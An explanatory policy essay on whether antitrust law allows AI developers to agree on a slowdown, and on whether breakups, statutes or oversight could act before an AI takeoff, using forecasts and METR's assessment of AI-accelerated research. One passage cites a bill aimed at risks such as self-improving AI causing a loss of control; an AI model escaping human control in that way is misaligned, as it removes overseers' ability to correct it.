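Lawyers disagree about how far competition law restricts agreements among AI developers to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the developers have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down when they could have agreed on safety procedures and let any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division,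 argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output and are legal. Joint safety standards also carry legal risk if companies agree not to exceed them. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

The existing protections are limited. Federal law partially protects joint research ventures that notify the government, but Just Security says this usually requires a formal contract, which rarely suits fast-moving AI research. A company can ask the antitrust agencies for an advance opinion, but getting one often takes months. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. A 2014 policy statement reassures companies that share technical information about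 cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that it does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates.

Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist agreed that the companies could talk about safety without one. They may both be right about talking, but that wouldn't settle whether companies could agree to delay a training run. Koenig (2026) reported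 in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a July bill from U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would let competitors agree to delay or limit AI development if their sole purpose was to reduce certain security risks. These include AI that improves itself in a way that could cause a loss of control. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before they started but would not have to wait for its approval, so a joint pause could begin within days.

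Companies might still hesitate to rely on the exemption. It is a defence, so a company would have to prove in court that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose. A plaintiff would argue that a developer about to lose its lead would benefit commercially from a pause, whatever its motives. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase the risks overall. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing markets applies only to its section on sharing information, so the exclusive-purpose test would be the main safeguard against a slowdown agreement becoming an ordinary cartel.

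Critics of Amodei's plan think it would become one anyway. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". A pause that bound every developer would tend to keep the current leaders in front. If it bound only the leaders, the others could catch up, which would reduce the concentration of power but give the leaders less reason to agree.

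A speed limit imposed by law would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. Amodei calls regulation the most effective method, since it would also bind developers that didn't want to cooperate. The executive branch can act without waiting for Congress if it already has a suitable legal power. According to thezvi in *AI #173*, the White House used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline on a Friday afternoon in June 2026, and they were still offline about a week later. But that order stopped the models' deployment, and a similar one would not necessarily stop a developer from using its models in-house for research. The order also depended on the judgement of a few officials, and a company in the middle of a surge would have a strong incentive to win them over.

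## Deciding when neither the speed nor the start date is known

A government has to choose among these tools before it knows when a takeoff will start or how long it will last, but it can still work out which combinations would leave enough time. The table applies the timing condition, R < H + W, to four cases. In the first three, the government relies on a contested breakup that takes seven years.

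| Case | Remedy lag (R) | Head start (H) | Window (W) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | 7 years | 2 years | 0.5 years | 4.5 years too late |
| Early and slow | 7 years | 2 years | 8 years | 3 years to spare |
| Late and fast | 7 years | 12 years | 0.5 years | 5.5 years to spare |
| Early and fast, with a statute | 1.5 years | 2 years | 0.5 years | 1 year to spare |

The start date can matter as much as the speed. Delaying the start of takeoff by ten years gives the lawsuit more time than lengthening the window by seven and a half years. So a fast takeoff doesn't necessarily make breakups pointless, and even a slow one may leave too little time. In the second case, a lawsuit that took ten years instead of seven would use up the three spare years.

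The shortest plausible window is half a year, but the first case fails even with a two-year window. The third case has less time to spare than it appears to if the aim is to create strong rivals. AT&T's history suggests that the market could take another two to six years to respond, and six years would leave no time to spare.

The statute in the fourth case is faster than any real example in the previous section. The Glass-Steagall Act took two years and five months from bill to separation. If the statute in the fourth case took that long, about a month would be left.

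The same arithmetic gives the earliest takeoff start date for which a lawsuit could produce a breakup in time. Suppose the Justice Department sued in January 2027 and separated the companies seven years later. With a window of six months, the breakup would be in time only if the takeoff began after the middle of 2033. With a window of two years, the takeoff would have to begin after January 2032. With a window of eight years, any start date would be late enough.

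### When forecasters expect powerful AI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

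*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new methods in August, but the forecast dates hardly changed. Halstead gave a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. These figures were lower than those from their model, which he thought were too confident.

In November the group's forecasts moved much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028.

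The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November.

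METR's estimate is a weak basis for such a large revision. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

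Other writers are more cautious. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. But Naam has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

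Larger groups of forecasters expect later dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the central date in late July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date | Years from January 2027 |
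|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers alone are preferable to the best human researchers without AI | 2027 | Up to 1 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam | August 2028 | 1.6 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including one of robotics | October 2032 | 5.8 |
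| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | About 20 |

These dates are hard to compare because only the first row describes something close to the start of a software intelligence explosion. AI could take over AI research while still being worse than most lawyers or accountants at their jobs, so a takeoff could begin well before machines outperformed humans at every task. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a successful agreement to pause would delay the date without proving the forecasts wrong.

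Changing only the definition of the milestone can shift a forecast by decades. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, almost 70 years after the date for AI outperforming humans at every task. The date for outperforming humans had moved 13 years closer since a survey the year before. Forecasts can therefore shift by more years than a lawsuit takes, even before the court schedules a trial.

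If the takeoff began in October 2032, a seven-year breakup begun in January 2027 would finish about nine months too late with a six-month window and about nine months early with a two-year window. If the takeoff began in 2027, the lawsuit would finish too late with either window, and if it began in 2047, there would be ample time. The decision therefore depends heavily on which group of forecasters is right, and there is no good way to average their forecasts. The November forecasts use newer evidence, but they come from a small group of people who know one another well and read the same reports. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even within that community, most people expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

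### Why an arrival date doesn't give the takeoff speed

An arrival forecast estimates H but does not directly show how quickly AI would improve afterwards. In its August forecasts, for example, the AI Futures Project moved its arrival dates slightly earlier, but it also changed its model to allow for the time developers need to train new systems, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Halstead made separate adjustments for the two questions. For the takeoff, he thought unknown delays might rule out the shortest results, so he set a six-month minimum in a quarter of his simulations. He also thought AI would speed up chip design and production, which the model left out, so he capped many of the longest takeoffs at two, five or ten years.

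Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which AI could fully automate research soon and still need a decade or more to become superintelligent, because ideas get harder to find or hardware is slow to improve. The start date and speed of takeoff are still related, though. If AI is already doubling the pace of research, that is evidence for both an early start and a strong feedback loop. Someone who becomes more confident of an early takeoff because of METR's report should probably also become more confident of a fast one. A lawsuit then looks less promising, because early and fast is the only combination in the table where it can't work.

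### A break-even calculation

A government could compare the options by their expected value:

expected value = p × B − C

Separation is worth attempting if p is greater than C/B, where p is the probability that the remedy arrives in time, B is its benefit if it does, and C is the cost of separation. The country bears this cost, which includes lost efficiencies and lower investment, even if the remedy comes too late.

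The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a separation costs 60 units and is worth 100 if it arrives in time. It is then worth pursuing only if the probability that it arrives in time is more than 60 percent. Suppose also that the takeoff has an 80 percent chance of beginning in two years and a 20 percent chance of beginning in twelve, and that the window is six months if the takeoff is fast and eight years if it is slow.

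A seven-year lawsuit fails only if the takeoff is both early and fast. If q is the probability of a fast takeoff, and speed is independent of the start date, then p = 1 − 0.8q. The lawsuit breaks even when q is 50 percent. A statute that takes effect in 18 months arrives in time in every case. Separation may do less good in a fast takeoff, because a developer can rent the same chips from an independent owner, so the last column reduces the benefit in that case from 100 to 40.

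| Probability of a fast takeoff | Seven-year lawsuit | 18-month statute | 18-month statute, smaller benefit if fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| 25% | +20 | +40 | +25 |
| 50% | 0 | +40 | +10 |
| 75% | −20 | +40 | −5 |
| 100% | −40 | +40 | −20 |

With the smaller benefit, the statute breaks even at a 67 percent chance of a fast takeoff. The break-even chance also depends on the start date. If early and late starts were equally likely, the lawsuit would break even at 80 percent instead of 50. If an early start were certain, it would break even at 40 percent.

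The example assumes that the government wins its case or passes its bill. A lower chance of success would shrink the expected gain or loss without moving the break-even point much, because most of the cost comes from the separation itself, which wouldn't happen if the government lost. But no government suit has produced a breakup since 1984, and a bill has no benefit unless it passes.

The choice of B matters most, and people could reasonably disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. Separation may be less likely to change the outcome of a fast takeoff, but that outcome would be more important. Someone who thought a decisive lead would be catastrophic could set B so high that a 1 percent chance of success justified the cost. Sarma and colleagues warn that such reasoning can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. It would also justify many other policies, and a legislature has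 time to pass only a few.

### Separate now, build oversight or wait

The best argument for separating now is that if the takeoff is early and fast, only a separation already in force could make a difference. The statute in the example has one year to spare, so a legislature that waited longer than that for better evidence would be too late. An early separation would also be useful in a slow takeoff, and it wouldn't depend on a regulator noticing that a surge had begun. Narechania and Sitaraman want a separation rule in advance, and the AI Now Institute has proposed several versions, but both are mainly concerned with competition and corporate power, and their case doesn't depend on a takeoff. The timing argument makes their case more urgent, but only if Congress could act nearly as fast as it did in the banking crisis of 1933.

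A government could instead focus on oversight that works within months, such as independent evaluators inside the companies, legal powers to pause training, and emergency orders. Sarma and colleagues come close to this position. They recommend investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, including technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and ways to track their progress. They think safety and security policies in particular should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building an evaluation agency too early is a much smaller mistake than building it too late. thezvi similarly considers a plan bad if it needs more time than we may have, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

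Oversight passes both parts of this test more easily than separation does, but it is currently weaker than its supporters want. Mother Jones points out that METR's access depends on company policy and that METR has far less independence than bank examiners are expected to have. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason not to publish the details, but not to withhold them from a government agency that could keep them secret. Oversight has a more serious limit even when a government has the information, because inspectors can report that one company is pulling far ahead but can't create a rival.

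The case for waiting is strongest if AI markets stay competitive. For now, Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about concentration in the market for models. ICLE cites the legal scholar Jonathan Barnett, who argued in 2024 against a "preemptive approach" in which regulators presume that large companies' practices are harmful and make the companies prove otherwise. He warns that regulators in a young market may suppress efficient practices before they have evidence to judge them. Sarma and colleagues add that this kind of harm is easy to overlook, since nobody can count inventions that people never pursued. A forced sale is also hard to reverse, so it is worth learning more first, even if the delay does some harm.

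But waiting uses up the head start, and if the takeoff is early and fast, the evidence that would justify a separation may arrive too late for the separation to help. How competitive the market is today is also poor evidence about a surge in which the leader might stop selling its products. Waiting is easiest to defend if one expects the takeoff to begin after the mid-2030s or to last for many years. For someone who takes a start before 2030 seriously, waiting means relying on oversight, which the government would then have to build.

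A legislature could combine these options by funding evaluators now and drafting, but not passing, a separation statute with a fixed deadline. Drafting would cost little and would settle many of the disputes about where one layer ends and the next begins. But companies could use the time to organise against the bill.

### Signs that should change the choice

A widening gap between the models developers use in-house and those they release would be a strong reason to stop waiting. METR's report covered three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times with the new unreleased models, compared with 1.7 in an earlier company document, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The analyst Peter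 Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is visible only when these models are included. If he is right, a competition authority that looks only at products on sale could think progress was steady while it was speeding up. The authority should ask developers how many months pass between finishing a model and releasing it, and how much of their computing goes to in-house use.

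Better measurements of the feedback loop would also help. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They want developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they split research spending between staff and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A result clearly above the threshold would make a short window more likely and favour fast oversight over a lawsuit. Surveys of staff are much less useful. Anthropic employees using its best in-house model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

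Developers' own warning thresholds also deserve attention, though it can be hard to tell what crossing one means. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

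A later or slower takeoff would become more likely, and a seven-year lawsuit more useful, if the length of real research tasks that AI can complete kept growing slowly, as Naam reports for OpenAI. A persistent shortage of chips, data or good ideas would have the same effect. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion.

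Market evidence should also matter. Cloud companies' delivery records could strengthen the case for separation at any takeoff speed. The case would be weaker if new developers reached the frontier without a cloud company's backing. Political changes can directly alter the timing condition. A binding limit on the speed of AI development would lengthen the window, and broad support in Congress for a separation bill with a fixed deadline would shorten the remedy lag.

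Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or when it does more than half of AI research. They advise against making the response automatic, because people dispute what a threshold means once AI has crossed it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. Their caution is reasonable for an irreversible step like a forced sale, but less persuasive for a temporary one. A government could automatically require an inspection, or a short pause while inspectors worked, and lift the requirement a few weeks later if the alarm was false.
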